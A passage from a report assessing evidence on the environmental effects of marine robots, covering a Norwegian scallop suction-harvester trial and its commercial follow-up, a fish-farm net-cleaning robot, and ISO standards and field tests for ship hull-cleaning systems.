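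| Run | Nozzle | Minutes | Pressure | Condition of the rejected animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four openings | 20 | 160 bar | Mostly unharmed, but the machine caught few scallops |
| 2 | Two of the four openings blocked | 30 | 160 bar | More than half of the scallops injured |
| 3 | Two openings blocked, skirt added at the back | 12 | 100 bar | More than half of the scallops injured, and the most fatal injuries among all animals |
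| 4 | One straight opening | 9 | 45 bar | Fewer than a fifth of the scallops injured, and about 10% of all animals fatally |

Sundet and colleagues list the pressures as suction, but the pressure from the water and air above is only about 4 bar at 30 metres, so no pump could lower it by 160 bar. The figures probably refer to the hydraulic pressure that drove the pump.

To describe the animal community, the team towed a small triangular dredge four times in the test area before the runs and five times along the machine's tracks afterwards. They also fixed a bag with 10-millimetre mesh over the outlet to catch animals that would otherwise have gone back to the seabed, and measured their injuries. An ROV filmed the bottom before and after each run.

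The dredge samples showed no change in the community apart from the scallops. The four hauls before the runs contained 37, 50, 36 and 43 species, and the five afterwards contained 48, 39, 26, 58 and 55. The haul with 26 species brought up only 5 litres of material, compared with 40 or 50 litres in the fullest hauls, so its low count is probably due more to the small sample than to the Harvester.

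In one less reassuring analysis, the team grouped the hauls by how similar their species were, and three hauls from the tracks of runs 3 and 4 differed from two of the hauls taken earlier. Sundet and colleagues write that the machine could have caused this difference. The three hauls could also have resembled one another because they came from the same track.

The video showed little obvious damage. There seemed to be fewer scallops after the runs, and some of the fine sediment between them appeared to be gone. A few starfish lay on their backs after one run. No stones had moved, and the scallops left behind the machine were open and feeding, which surprised the team.

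### Injuries to the rejected animals

The bags gave the most informative results. Before looking at the injuries, the team sorted the animals into six groups by whether they could move away, whether they had a shell or tube, and how fast their populations recover.

| Group | Description and examples | Expected vulnerability | Injuries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow or fixed, unprotected, slow to recover: anemones, brittle stars, urchins | High | Fewest fatal injuries |
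| B | Slow or fixed, unprotected, quick to recover: moss animals | Moderate | More than in the shelled groups |
| C | Slow or fixed, with a shell or tube, slow to recover: scallops | Moderate | Few |
| D | Mobile, unprotected, slow to recover: crabs | Moderate | More than in the shelled groups |
| E | Slow or fixed, with a shell or tube, quick to recover: tube worms | Low | Mostly unharmed |
| F | Mobile, quick to recover, little protection: small shrimps, hermit crabs | Low | Mostly fatal |

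At the two ends of the vulnerability ranking, the results were almost the reverse of what the team had expected. The team had rated shrimps and hermit crabs as less vulnerable because they can flee, but those that failed to flee usually died. Hermit crabs also tend to abandon their shells under stress, which leaves them soft and exposed inside a machine. The bags contained few shrimps and hermit crabs, perhaps because most had escaped, so the total number of deaths in this group may have been small. Still, a hazard analysis done without sea trials would probably have repeated the team's mistake.

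Urchins, starfish and brittle stars belong to group A, which had the fewest fatal injuries, yet Sundet and colleagues conclude that these animals will probably die in large numbers. Both could be true if injuries that looked minor, such as broken arms, killed the animals later. Nobody tested this, because the team preserved the animals in formalin after returning to land. Keeping some of them alive in a tank for a few weeks would have shown whether they survived their injuries.

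The fourth run suggests that changes to the design could reduce injuries. It used the lowest pressure and a nozzle without bends, and Sundet and colleagues think that both helped. But the crew changed the pressure, nozzle, location and length of the run at the same time, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Repeating each combination several times on the same patch of seabed would show whether lowering the pump pressure alone would reduce injuries.

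### How much damage the trial could have missed

The dredge samples could not have ruled out a substantial loss of species. The species totals from the nine hauls give a 90 per cent confidence interval from a loss of about 9 species per haul to a gain of about 17. This interval is too narrow, because three of the five later hauls came from one track and were not independent. Detecting the loss of a fifth of the species would have taken about 27 hauls before the runs and another 27 after them, given the variation between hauls.

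The counting method also hid changes in the most common animals. The team counted large and rare animals individually but put abundant ones into five classes, the highest of which was "more than 100". A fall from 1,000 tube worms to 101 would not have changed the class. Scallops, the machine's target, were "common" or "very common" in every haul from the test area, both before and after harvesting.

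Several other features of the design weakened the evidence:

- The four hauls taken outside the test area all dated from before the runs, so there was no control with which to compare the later samples.
- Hauls along the tracks may have missed the strips that the Harvester had worked, as Sundet and colleagues acknowledge.
- The sampling dredge also injures animals. In one haul from the tracks, all 11 daisy brittle stars had broken arms, but some of those caught before the runs had broken arms too.
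- The last samples came within two days of the runs, too early to show delayed deaths or recovery.

The most important missing figure is the bycatch. The bags caught only what the machine rejected. The larger animals that it kept with the scallops count as dead, but the team did not weigh or count them, or measure the scallop catch. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of the proportion of rejected animals that were fatally injured, but does not show how many animals die for each tonne of scallops.

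TauTech paid for the study and hired the ship, which is a reason for caution. But the scientists worked for research institutes and listed most of the main weaknesses themselves. They had planned a much more intensive trial with more runs, and they warned that commercial fishing would be far heavier and on different types of seabed. They recommended that, once any fishery had begun, new studies examine the animals, the sediment and the seabed's ability to recover. The study is good evidence that a few passes of the machine do not wreck a scallop bed as heavy dredges did, but it is weak evidence about smaller harms.

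### From 71 minutes to 15,000 tonnes a year

A fishery also needed enough scallops. In December 2019 Sundet and Zimmermann surveyed three beds around Bear Island, south of Svalbard, and estimated that they held about 125,000 tonnes. The margins of error were wide. The estimate for the largest bed was 52,000 tonnes, give or take 40,000. They ran 10,000 simulations of 50 years of fishing and concluded that the three beds could supply about 15,000 tonnes a year.

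That calculation assumes that fishing does not affect scallops younger than seven years. The Balsfjord results cast some doubt on this assumption, because most of the scallops that the machine rejected in the last three runs were small, and it injured many of them. Most of the injuries looked survivable, so the error may be modest. But a stock model for this fishery should include a measured death rate for rejected young scallops, and nobody has measured that rate at commercial fishing intensity.

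Norway granted Ava Ocean a research quota of up to 15,000 tonnes of scallops a year for five years, according to the company's *Historic day as new seabed seafood adventure kicks off in Norway*. At about 70 grams each, that is about 214 million scallops a year. The surveyed beds average about one scallop per square metre, so taking the full quota could mean working about 210 square kilometres a year, even if the machine picked up every scallop in its path. Working only the densest patches would reduce this area considerably.

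The number of other animals affected could be large too. Suppose the machine rejected one other animal for every scallop it kept, and fatally injured 10 per cent of those it rejected, as in the best run at Balsfjord. Harvesting a full quota would then kill about 21 million animals a year, in addition to those kept with the catch. The true figure might be much lower or higher, because the ratio is a guess.

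Ava Ocean's claims have gone further than this evidence supports. Shortly before the ship Arctic Pearl sailed, the company's chief executive, Øystein Tvedt, said the goal was to prove that it was "possible to harvest without harming the ecosystems on the seabed". The first scallops came aboard in December 2022. In Ava Ocean's *Harvesting success for world’s first non-invasive seabed fishing gear*, Tvedt reported "hardly any bycatch", and the company credited its licence to the "documented gentleness" of the harvester. A later company announcement refers to the "documented non-invasive nature of the concept". The Balsfjord trial supports "gentler than a heavy dredge", at least provisionally, but not "non-invasive", since the machine removed animals and probably fine sediment, and killed some of the animals it put back.

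The equipment has also changed since the trial. In 2019 the developers were still aiming to keep the whole machine off the bottom. Nor-Fishing's *New and gentle catching method for deep-water scallop fishing* (2024) describes the current version, Ava Ray, as a basket that uses a pump system and works just above the seabed. That should leave less of a mark, but a stronger or wider flow of water could pick up more sediment and small animals. As with an update to recognition software, the old test result does not automatically apply to the new version.

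Arctic Pearl caught scallops worth 107 million Norwegian kroner (roughly £8.5 million) in its first year, but it had trouble with its onboard factory, and the company decided to replace the ship. Its successor, Ava Pearl, was nearly ready in May 2026, according to FiskerForum's *Scallop harvester approaches completion* (2026), which again called the technology "non-invasive". If the five years run from the first trip, they will end in December 2027, and replacing the ship will have used up part of that time.

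### The missing follow-up

The quota came with a promise of better evidence. SINTEF, a research organisation that helped develop the technology, reported in *A vessel that ‘hand-picks’ its catch from the seabed* that Arctic Pearl would work with the Institute of Marine Research to document the machine's effects on bottom animals and habitats. SeafoodSource's *Ava Ocean pioneering precision scallop harvesting technology* added that the test fishery would report all its catch data. Yet nobody appears to have published an independent study of the fishery's effects on the seabed. Publishing the ship's catch records would at least let outsiders calculate the bycatch per tonne, the main figure missing from Balsfjord.

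In August 2022, before the first catch, Zimmermann, Stokkeland and colleagues (2023) surveyed two scallop beds north of Svalbard, the first survey there in 30 years. They were assessing the stock, not the fishery's effects, but they also filmed the seabed inside and outside protected areas. If fishing began outside, this footage could provide some of the baseline data for a before-after-control-impact study, with the protected areas as the control. The biologists would first have to check that the fished and protected areas had similar depths, currents and animals.

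The Institute of Marine Research (2023) recommended adding these beds to the trial fishery so the catch would come from a larger stock. This would reduce the risk of overfishing any one bed, but would also expose more seabed to the machine before anyone had measured its effects. A reasonable compromise would be to open part of one bed first and leave the rest alone for a few years.

Fiskeridirektoratet's *Økosystembasert fiskeriforvaltning* (2026), a paper by the fisheries directorate for a June 2026 meeting, mentions several applications to use remotely operated vehicles that pick or suck up their catch. The directorate regularly grants exemptions for such trials and asks the operators to collect data and write reports. It now wants to review whether those requirements are adequate, and to follow up the reporting so that it gets the data needed to judge whether a harvest is sustainable.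 It considers this necessary before new technology can move from trials to regular use. That order is sensible, but trials that go ahead under the old requirements may not produce the data needed to judge sustainability.

### How autonomous the machine is

People still make the main decisions in the Norwegian fishery. The ship Arctic Pearl carried a crew of 25 on its first trip. FiskerForum's *Vision and control for sustainable scalloping* describes two harvesters on the ship that run on a vision and control system from Scantrol. Such a system can steady the equipment without deciding where to fish.

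The search for scallops is becoming more autonomous. The Norwegian industry group Ocean Autonomy Cluster describes plans to use CORAX, an AUV from Skarv Technologies, in the Barents Sea. It can work for 24 hours on a battery, up to 30 kilometres from the ship. Its onboard software recognises objects in images and changes the search pattern based on what it finds. The AUV then sends the results to the ship, where the crew plans the harvest. The oyster project in Chesapeake Bay divides the work in a similar way.

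SINTEF's *PresiSkjell*, the description of an earlier mapping project, suggests that better maps could reduce the area the harvester covers. But they could also lead the ship to every dense patch, including small ones that crews would once have missed and that may have helped neighbouring ground recover. The effect on the seabed therefore depends on whether the operator uses the maps to fish less ground for the same catch or to catch more.

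A picking robot recognises an animal before touching it, so its bycatch depends largely on its software. The Harvester, a suction machine, draws in loose material first and sorts it afterwards, and at Balsfjord it sorted mainly by size. Even perfect recognition would not protect a shrimp that had already gone through the pump. The injury rates from Balsfjord are therefore a poor estimate for a robot with a gripper, but a useful starting point for the remotely operated suction machines that companies now want to test in Norway.

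### Comparison with dredging

There are better measurements of dredges. *Effects of scallop dredging on macrobenthic communities in west Iceland* (2006) combined data from stock surveys and the commercial fishery in Breidafjordur and found that bycatch made up 28 per cent of the total catch. That figure excludes the animals that a dredge crushes and leaves on the bottom. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Bottom Trawling and Scallop Dredging in the Arctic* notes that towed gear easily destroys fragile structures that rise above the seabed, such as corals and sponges. In Cardigan Bay, a soft coral lost biomass with every pass of the dredge.

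The suction machine very probably does less damage than this. It left stones in place, and most of the animals it rejected seemed likely to survive. However, nobody has harvested neighbouring plots with the two machines and counted the animals in both, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Dredges also vary. Sundet and colleagues thought the light dredges used on the Norwegian coast probably had a limited effect, so a comparison with the heavy dredges of the 1980s would overstate the new machine's advantage.

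For the beds around Svalbard, the fair comparison is with undisturbed seabed rather than with a dredge, because without the new machine those beds would probably not be harvested. Ava Ocean also hopes to expand abroad, and where its machine would replace working dredges, a side-by-side trial would be the right test.

Harvesting scallops does some harm however gently the machine works. It removes the sponges, hydroids and moss animals that live on the scallops' shells, and this growth was especially heavy near Bear Island. Young scallops need stones and empty shells to settle on, and are often attached to the shells of dead scallops. A machine that carried away many large empty shells could therefore reduce the next generation without injuring any young scallops. Crews could return the empty shells to the same bed, and a follow-up study could count how many young scallops settle there.

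A scallop bed can take longer to recover than any trial has lasted so far. Around Bear Island, the 2019 survey found scallops in amounts broadly similar to those of the 1980s, except in an area south-west of the island where they had gone from plentiful to rare. Iceland closed its main scallop fishery in 2003, but the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Iceland Scallop* (2025) reports that the biomass index in Breidafjordur is at its lowest since camera surveys began in 2014. Dredging may not be the main reason for the low biomass, since several factors led to the closure and a small fishery has since resumed. Still, one bed's recovery does not mean that another will recover.

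### Comparison with deep-sea mining

The trial of a nodule-mining machine in the Pacific in 2022 is the closest well-studied parallel. Nodules, like scallop shells, are hard objects on which other animals live, and the machine stirs up sediment as it removes them from the seabed. Biologists studied both that trial and the dredging experiment in Cardigan Bay far more thoroughly than the trial in Balsfjord.

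| | Balsfjord suction trial | Cardigan Bay dredging experiment | Pacific mining trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | 71 minutes in four runs | About 1,100 hours at 13 sites | More than 80 kilometres of driving |
| Unworked sites sampled afterwards | None | Four | Two |
| Time from the work to the last samples | Up to two days | Four months | Two months |
| Main result | No clear change apart from scallops | Damage rose with each pass, and a soft coral had not recovered | 37% fewer animals in the tracks |

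Deep-sea animals live in far calmer conditions than those on a scallop bed, so the 37 per cent loss does not predict what would happen there. The sediment results are more relevant. Sundet and colleagues did not study the cloud raised by the Harvester, but wrote that sand and mud settling on the bottom generally have little effect on the animals there. In the Pacific, though, the community under the settled sediment became less diverse. The strong tidal currents around Bear Island may clear sediment away quickly, and the local animals may be used to it. Sediment traps and animal samples at several distances from the harvester's path would show whether that is true.

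Stewart and colleagues also published counts from unworked sites in the Pacific, so a critic can correct the 37 per cent figure for natural change. This correction isn't possible for Balsfjord because the team took no later samples from untouched ground. Two control areas and a few return visits would cost a commercial test fishery little compared with a catch worth 107 million kroner in a year.

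### A robot that cleans fish-farm nets

Another Norwegian trial shows how the wording of a result can mislead even when the study has a comparison group. Seaweed, mussels and other growth clog the nets of salmon farms, and farmers usually remove it with high-pressure water. The company Probotic has developed a robot to clean the nets instead. The research company Akvaplan-niva tested the robot with Probotic and two fish farmers, and Probotic paid for part of the work.

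The team compared pens with and without the robot at the same farm, using the same group of fish. The robot had no detectable negative effect on the salmon's appetite or death rate. Akvaplan-niva called for larger studies to get more reliable data, so the result is best treated as inconclusive.

Akvaplan-niva applies different standards to the two methods in its summary. It reports that the robot had "no adverse effects" on deaths or appetite compared with traditional pressure washing, because the team found none. But it reports that the team could not conclude that traditional washing was harmless. Both statements might be true of both methods. Together, they make the robot look safer, but showing that it is safer would require a direct comparison large enough to detect a difference.

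The conclusion about the robot also concerns farmed fish, not the wild animals around the pens. The project counted particles in the water during cleaning and identified the species growing on the nets, partly to look for links with gill disease. To build on those measurements with an environmental test, the team could clean similar nets with each method, catch the debris drifting out of the pens, and measure how much reaches the seabed and how much of it is still alive.

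## Evidence from standard tests of robots that inspect and clean ship hulls

The scientists at Balsfjord had to devise their own test for the scallop harvester, so their results are hard to compare with results for other machines. Companies that clean ships' hulls have had a common method since January 2025, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20679. It describes how to test any in-water cleaning system on a ship, whether a diver, a remote pilot or the machine's own software controls it. Robots that only inspect hulls appear to have no such test, although some share technology with cleaning robots.

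### Inspection and cleaning

Inspection robots mostly look at the hull, though those that crawl also touch it. Cleaning robots remove growth with brushes or water jets. According to ISO's *Testing of ship biofouling in-water cleaning systems* (2025), cleaning can release living organisms, tiny pieces of plastic from the paint, and biocides, the poisons that many hull paints contain to keep growth off. This happens when the cleaning unit doesn't capture everything it dislodges, or when the treatment equipment returns the captured water to the harbour still polluted.

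Hull inspection and cleaning increasingly share a platform because both need a machine that can follow a curved steel surface, track its position and cover the whole area. Bayonet Sweep, for example, uses navigation technology from EverClean, according to Marine Technology News. Cleaning also involves inspection, since the operator has to know what is growing on the hull beforehand and what remains afterwards.

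Tests of cleaning are more developed than tests of inspection, probably because more money and regulation depend on them. A companion standard, ISO 6319, puts the average increase in fuel consumption from biofouling at 9 per cent (ISO's *Conducting and documenting in-water cleaning of biofouling on ships*, 2026), so shipowners have a strong reason to clean. Ports worry about invasive species and copper, so cleaning companies need evidence to get permission. Companies that only film hulls have had less reason to pay for tests.

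### Surveying the hull

The method in ISO 20679 developed from the *Guidelines for Testing Ship Biofouling In-Water Cleaning Systems* (2022). Two American groups, the Alliance for Coastal Technologies (ACT) and the Maritime Environmental Resource Center (MERC), produced the guidelines with experts from several countries. Mario Tamburri, a marine scientist at the University of Maryland, led the work.

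Under the guidelines, an independent organisation tests the system on at least three ships, chosen to match the company's claims. For example, if the company says its robot can clean any paint, the ships should have different paints. On each ship, the testers choose two similar areas of hull, perhaps 20 to 30 metres long and running from the waterline to the keel. The robot cleans one and leaves the other as a control. Divers survey both areas before and after, so each test is a small before-after-control-impact study.

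The divers place a frame one metre square at six or more random spots on each type of surface and photograph everything inside it. If the water is too murky for photographs, they identify what is growing at 50 fixed points in the frame. They count any visible plant or animal as growth, alive or dead, because this is easier to judge and errs on the side of caution. In the guidelines' example, which has four types of surface, surveying one area once takes 312 photographs. Surveying the cleaned area and the control before and after cleaning would therefore take 1,248 photographs per ship.

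The timing of the tests depends on the kind of cleaning. Reactive cleaning removes established macrofouling (visible growth such as barnacles and mussels), so the divers do both surveys within three days of the job. Proactive cleaning removes slime, a film of microbes, before anything larger can grow. A test of whether it works must last at least a year, with the robot cleaning as often as its maker recommends. But the guidelines require water samples from only one cleaning, at the start of the year. A port would learn little from those samples about how much copper the robot releases later, after many cleanings have worn the paint.

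### Sampling the water and the debris

While the robot cleans, the testers pump water from two places at once for at least 90 minutes. One hose sits on the cleaning unit, at the point where debris is most likely to escape. The other is at least 50 metres away, in water that the cleaning does not affect. Each hose fills three containers in turn, taking 30 minutes for each. Each container holds 20 to 40 litres, so water enters at about a litre a minute.

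The testers fill the containers slowly because a robot may release most of its debris in bursts, for instance when it turns or crosses a curved part of the hull. A bottle filled in a few seconds could miss every burst or contain only water from one. They sample both places at the same time so that they don't mistake the effect of a changing tide or a passing ship for an effect of the robot. They also take eight background samples over three days, from the day before the cleaning to the day after, to learn how much the harbour water varies on its own.

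A laboratory measures the suspended solids, particle sizes, organic carbon, biocides and plastics in the water. Organic carbon indicates how much biological material is present, but the guidelines do not include a count of living organisms in the harbour. The tests could therefore miss invasive species, because a few dozen larvae could be enough to start a population but would add almost nothing to the organic carbon.

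If the system captures its debris, the testers also use hoses to sample the water entering and leaving the treatment equipment, which may settle, filter or disinfect it. The most important comparison is between the discharged water and the background water, because a treatment unit can remove most of a pollutant and still discharge a harmful amount if the incoming water is dirty enough. The testers also record the solid waste and what happens to it. For disinfection, they check that the equipment delivers the intended dose instead of counting surviving organisms.

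A test report under ISO 20679 includes the ship's recent voyages, the age and type of its paint, the operator's experience and the robot's settings. Companies may keep some technical details confidential. The standard also covers audits and data quality, so an outsider should be able to check how the testers got their figures.

### No pass mark

ISO 20679 sets a test method but leaves limits for copper, plastic and remaining growth to individual authorities. This is reasonable, because a busy industrial dock and a bay with oyster farms may need different limits. But without limits in the standard, no robot can "pass" it, and a company that has tested its robot under it may have good or bad results.

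The standard also lets users choose the parts that suit the system and their budget. A company could test only flat areas of hull and truthfully report following ISO 20679, although growth is often heaviest in niche areas such as gratings, rudders and thruster tunnels. A port should therefore ask which parts of the test the company did.

A full test on three ships can expose a bad system, but it cannot show that failures are rare. A robot that broke a port's limits on 63 per cent of ships would still have a 5 per cent chance of meeting them on all three (0.37 cubed). ISO warns that results may not hold in other circumstances. The shipping associations ICS and BIMCO were less cautious about their own certification procedure. They said it gave confidence that a certified company could clean "without any negative impacts on the environment", which no test on a handful of ships could support.

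### ISO 6319 and the individual job

ISO 20679 describes how to test a system, while ISO 6319, published in March 2026, describes how to plan, carry out and document a cleaning. Before the job, the cleaning company reviews earlier inspections and the ship's recent voyages to judge what is growing on the hull. If that is still unclear, someone has to inspect the areas due for cleaning. The company also needs trained operators and a contingency plan for events such as losing equipment, releasing waste or finding more growth than expected. Afterwards it reports which areas it cleaned and which it did not, with pictures of the cleaned areas, details of how waste was captured, and anything that went wrong.

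The standard requires capture for macrofouling but not for slime, so it also requires training in telling the two apart by eye. It notes that some systems work autonomously, and their software would have to make that judgement. If a slime-cleaning robot without capture failed to recognise a patch of young barnacles, it would brush them into the harbour. Its maker should therefore report the software's recall for small barnacles. The ACT/MERC guidelines allow testers to assess a robot's ability to avoid macrofouling, and this should be compulsory for autonomous robots.

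Under ISO 6319, the company must also show that its equipment does not cause "a statistically significant increase" in harmful substances above the background level and what the paint releases anyway. The evidence must come from tests that follow ISO 20679 or an equivalent the port accepts, in conditions similar to those of the planned job. The port then decides whether the expected concentrations are acceptable.

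The requirement for similar conditions is useful, but the statistical requirement is easy to meet with few samples. With three samples from each place, an ordinary significance test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase only if it is about three times the standard deviation. If copper readings typically vary by 30 per cent of the background level, copper would have to almost double to be detected that reliably. A port could avoid this problem by requiring an equivalence test.

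The standard also requires companies to consider whether a cleaning system and a paint are compatible, meaning that the system does not damage the paint in a way that shortens its life or weakens its performance. The standard does not explain how to measure compatibility, and a BIMCO representative told Port Technology that a method for testing it still had to be developed (*IMO finalises in-water cleaning guidance*).

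### Two ships, two very different results

An early version of the test shows why the choice of ship matters so much. *In-Water Cleaning and Capture to Remove Ship Biofouling* (Tamburri, Davidson and colleagues, 2020) tested one system on two ships in the United States. A diver steered the cleaning unit, which had rotating brushes under a shroud. A pump sent the debris to a container on shore, where equipment let it settle and filtered out particles down to 5 micrometres.

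The *Savannah*, a retired nuclear-powered ship in Baltimore, had ten-year-old copper paint under a thick layer of barnacles, mussels and other animals. The *Cape Orlando*, in Alameda, California, had three-year-old copper paint under a layer that was mostly slime, with patches of larger growth.

| | *Savannah*, Baltimore | *Cape Orlando*, Alameda |
|---|---|---|
| Hull covered by growth before cleaning | 99.3% | 100% |
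| Hull covered by growth after cleaning | 17.6% | 6.3% |
| Waste collected, in 55-gallon drums | 15 | 3 |
| Dissolved copper in the discharged water, micrograms per litre | Below 0.5 | 273 |
| Total copper in the discharged water, micrograms per litre | Below 8 | 704 |
| Dissolved zinc in the discharged water, micrograms per litre | Below 1 | 1,354 |

The system removed 82 per cent of the growth from one ship and 94 per cent from the other. Most of the remaining growth was in narrow strips the diver had missed or in clumps the brushes had only partly cleared. A robot that tracks its position accurately might miss fewer strips, but better steering would not help the brushes clear the clumps.

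Cleaning the *Cape Orlando* caused far more pollution than cleaning the *Savannah*, although the growth on the *Savannah* made it look dirtier. The *Cape Orlando*'s newer paint still contained plenty of biocide, and the dissolved copper in the discharged water was about 45 times the limit of 6.1 micrograms per litre that applied in Baltimore. A company that had tested its system only on the *Savannah* could have presented it as safe for copper paint. The rule in ISO 6319 about similar conditions should prevent this if ports check the age of the paint.

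The treatment equipment in Alameda removed a lot of copper. The incoming water contained up to 11,518 micrograms of copper per litre, and the discharge contained about 94 per cent less than that peak. Removing 99 per cent would still have left 115 micrograms per litre. Dissolved metal was the main difficulty because it passes through filters. The dissolved zinc in the discharge was within the range the team had measured in the incoming water, so the equipment may have removed almost none of it. The team recommended adding a material that binds metals.

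Copper readings near the hull were low on both ships, but the team may have missed small releases because it sampled beside the ship instead of on the cleaning unit. It concluded that future tests should sample from the unit to detect such releases, and the later guidelines adopted this.

A severe storm in Baltimore also prevented the trial's first survey of the control area, so only the *Cape Orlando* had a complete before-after-control-impact comparison. The team tried to make the suction visible by sticking packs of dye to the hull, but the cleaning unit pushed them along in front of it. A diver then released dye by hand near the shroud, and it disappeared inside within 2.5 seconds. This showed that the pump was drawing in water at that spot, but it did not measure how much debris escaped elsewhere.

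### The problem of measuring capture

Buyers and regulators would like to know what percentage of the debris a robot captures. Tamburri, Scianni and Georgiades (2025), in *Debris capture during in-water cleaning of ship biofouling*, argue that nobody can measure this percentage on a real ship, because escaped debris mixes with the harbour water and cannot be collected and weighed.

Subtracting the captured debris from the amount removed does not reliably show how much the robot lost. Suppose surveyors estimate that the robot removed 1,000 kilograms of growth, give or take 200, and the drums contain 900. The robot could have lost between zero and 300 kilograms, so it captured between 75 and 100 per cent. A company and its critics could therefore cite different figures from the same test.

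Some researchers have proposed measuring how much debris a robot captures in a large tank with artificial barnacles, which would let them account for all the debris and compare two designs fairly. Tamburri, Scianni and Georgiades accept that such trials are useful during development, but they doubt that a tank can represent the variety of hull shapes, paints, growth and currents that a robot encounters in use. They propose that regulators set limits for pollutants in the water and let companies choose how to meet them, with or without capture. In their view, a Norwegian proposal that cleaners achieve "the highest possible capture rate" is of little use without a way to determine that rate.

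They also warn against limits that are easy to measure but miss the main danger. One example is a ban on particles larger than 10 micrometres in discharged water, similar to the rules for ships' ballast water. The system in Alameda filtered to 5 micrometres, so it could have met such a limit while discharging hundreds of micrograms of dissolved copper per litre.

Limits on concentration do not restrict the total amount released. Ten robots that each stay just below the limit release ten times as much copper as one. To find the total, a port with many cleanings would need to multiply the concentration from each cleaning by the volume of water discharged and add up the results.

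### The suspended study of 2024

In 2024 an attempt to test several hull-cleaning services in the same way produced almost no usable data. The study was meant to determine whether removing slime measurably changed the water around a ship. An industry alliance commissioned it through GloFouling Partnerships, a project of the IMO and two other international bodies. Six companies from the alliance agreed to take part, four of them with systems that captured debris. Tamburri, who wrote the plan, later described what happened in *Evaluation of Possible Changes to Water Quality*.

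The first test, of the paint maker Jotun's Hull Skater robot, took place on 1 July 2024 in the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. Tamburri could not travel and followed it by video link. The testing organisation took the background samples from the wrong place, did not take them at the same time as the samples at the cleaning unit, and did not collect water at the unit continuously. These errors would have made it impossible to tell whether a difference between the samples came from the robot, the tide or the time of sampling. The team declared the test invalid and did not analyse the samples.

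Tamburri attended the second test, of Greensea IQ's system at a cruise terminal in Miami on 10 August. This time the testers collected the samples properly, but they then used plastic containers, which were unsuitable for samples that would be tested for plastic, and analysed too little water for that measurement. They also did not analyse each sample three times, so they could not tell how much of the variation in the readings came from the laboratory method. According to Tamburri, this made it impossible to compare the cleaning unit statistically with the background.

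Repeat analysis is normal scientific practice, but the plan did not explicitly require it. The plan was part of the testing organisation's contract, so the organisation did not have to do the extra work, which would have cost more. The alliance suspended the study on 3 October, before anyone had tested the other four systems. Only Greensea IQ received the limited data from its own test.

This shows how much can go wrong in an independent test even when the companies cooperate and an expert has written the plan, but it is not evidence that the robots pollute. Administrative delays had cut a one-year schedule to eight months. The testing organisation had few staff available, and some ships were at anchor, where sampling is harder than at a dock. Few organisations know how to test hull cleaning. Many have experience with ballast water, but Tamburri found that those methods often do not transfer.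 It can be hard to find testers who are both independent and experienced, since the people who know a cleaning system best usually work for its maker. Tamburri recommended more detailed plans, written procedures and practice runs.

Even if completed, the study would have filled only part of the gap. The team planned to use one ship per company, chosen by the company, whereas the ACT/MERC guidelines call for at least three ships per system. The team also planned to anonymize and pool the results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but an average over six systems could hide one that released far more copper than the others.

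### Is light cleaning benign?

Jotun sells both hull paint and the Hull Skater. Its regulatory affairs manager, Petter Korslund, told Workboat365 that many ports lack detailed knowledge of hull cleaning and are "often unnecessarily sceptical" (*New Hull Cleaning Standard Set to Support Cleaner Shipping*). But Tamburri's report on the 2024 study says there is "little independent data" to support the common assumption that removing slime is relatively benign.

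Light cleaning should do less damage because slime comes off more easily than barnacles, so the brushes can be softer and should remove less paint. Tamburri, Scianni and Georgiades think that some proactive systems may not increase the release of biocides or plastics, for example when they clean only slime from a hard paint that growth cannot grip well. Refusing to let ships clean can also do harm, because a ship that leaves with a fouled hull burns more fuel and may carry the animals on its hull to the next port.

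But slime can contain disease-causing microbes, seaweed spores and the larvae of larger animals. Proactive cleaning also happens often. If a robot cleaned a ship every week and each cleaning released a twentieth as much copper as a single heavy cleaning, the robot would release 2.6 times as much copper over a year as the heavy cleaning.

Hulls can also carry organisms larger than slime. The four companies with capture systems struggled to find test ships that they could guarantee had only slime. Their robots could have collected an occasional barnacle, but a robot without capture would have had to avoid it. The exemption from capture in ISO 6319 therefore depends on whether the hull has only slime on it, as well as on how harmless the slime is.

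Ports are right to be sceptical for now. Jotun has a commercial interest in the answer, although it volunteered its robot for an independent test, and the testing organisation made the errors that invalidated that test. Korslund also said that there are "significant quality differences between hull cleaning systems", which is a good reason to test each one. A port that distrusts light cleaning could allow it on a few ships, with proper sampling, and publish the results, since refusing every request would produce no new data.

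### A test for inspection robots

ISO 20679 defines in-water cleaning as the "intentional removal of biofouling", a definition that excludes a crawler accidentally knocking barnacles off while filming a hull. Like barnacles removed by cleaning, these could be alive and not native to the harbour. ISO 6319 would require a cleaning robot to capture them, but an inspection robot normally has no equipment to do this. Security robots such as Bayonet Sweep may also have to search any ship that arrives, including heavily fouled ships that a slime-cleaning robot would avoid.

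When an IMO sub-committee completed its guidance on in-water cleaning, it agreed that further guidance was still needed on how to conduct inspections, Marine Link reported. A test of inspection robots could reuse much of the cleaning method. The robot would drive its normal search pattern over one area of hull and leave a similar area untouched for comparison. Any robot that scrapes the hull to inspect the metal should undergo the full cleaning test.

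Coating wear would be one of the two main measurements. ISO 6319 notes that the wheels of cleaning systems can disturb a ship's paint, and inspection crawlers may have similar wheels. Testers can measure the thickness of the paint with a gauge that does not damage it, but the wear from one pass may be too small to detect. Suppose readings vary by 20 micrometres from place to place and each pass removes half a micrometre. The rule of thumb for sample sizes gives

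16 × 20² / 0.5² = 25,600 readings in each area

If the robot drove over the same strip 50 times and the wear added up, the loss would be 25 micrometres, and about 10 readings in each area would be enough. Fifty passes are also roughly what a ship would receive in a year of weekly inspections. The testers should include soft paints, look for scratches as well as thinning, and sample the water beside the wheels for copper.

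For the other main measurement, dislodged growth, testers should instead measure the first pass separately, because it probably removes most of the loose animals. Divers could photograph the same frames before and after that pass, and a fine net fixed behind the robot for the test could catch whatever comes off. Biologists could then keep some of the catch in clean seawater for a few weeks to see what survives.

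The wash from a swimming robot's thrusters could also dislodge growth, so testers would need to vary the robot's distance from the hull. An ROV's cable can rub against the ship. Tamburri, Scianni and Georgiades expect hoses, tethers and divers to contribute relatively little to the pollution from cleaning, but recommend not ignoring them until more is known. For an inspection robot without brushes, such contact could cause a much larger share of the pollution. Divers also touch the hull, so a diver should inspect a third area for comparison. After each run, the testers should rinse the robot and examine the rinse water, because growth caught in its wheels could travel to the next ship.

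## Evidence from oil spill test tanks and comparisons of response methods

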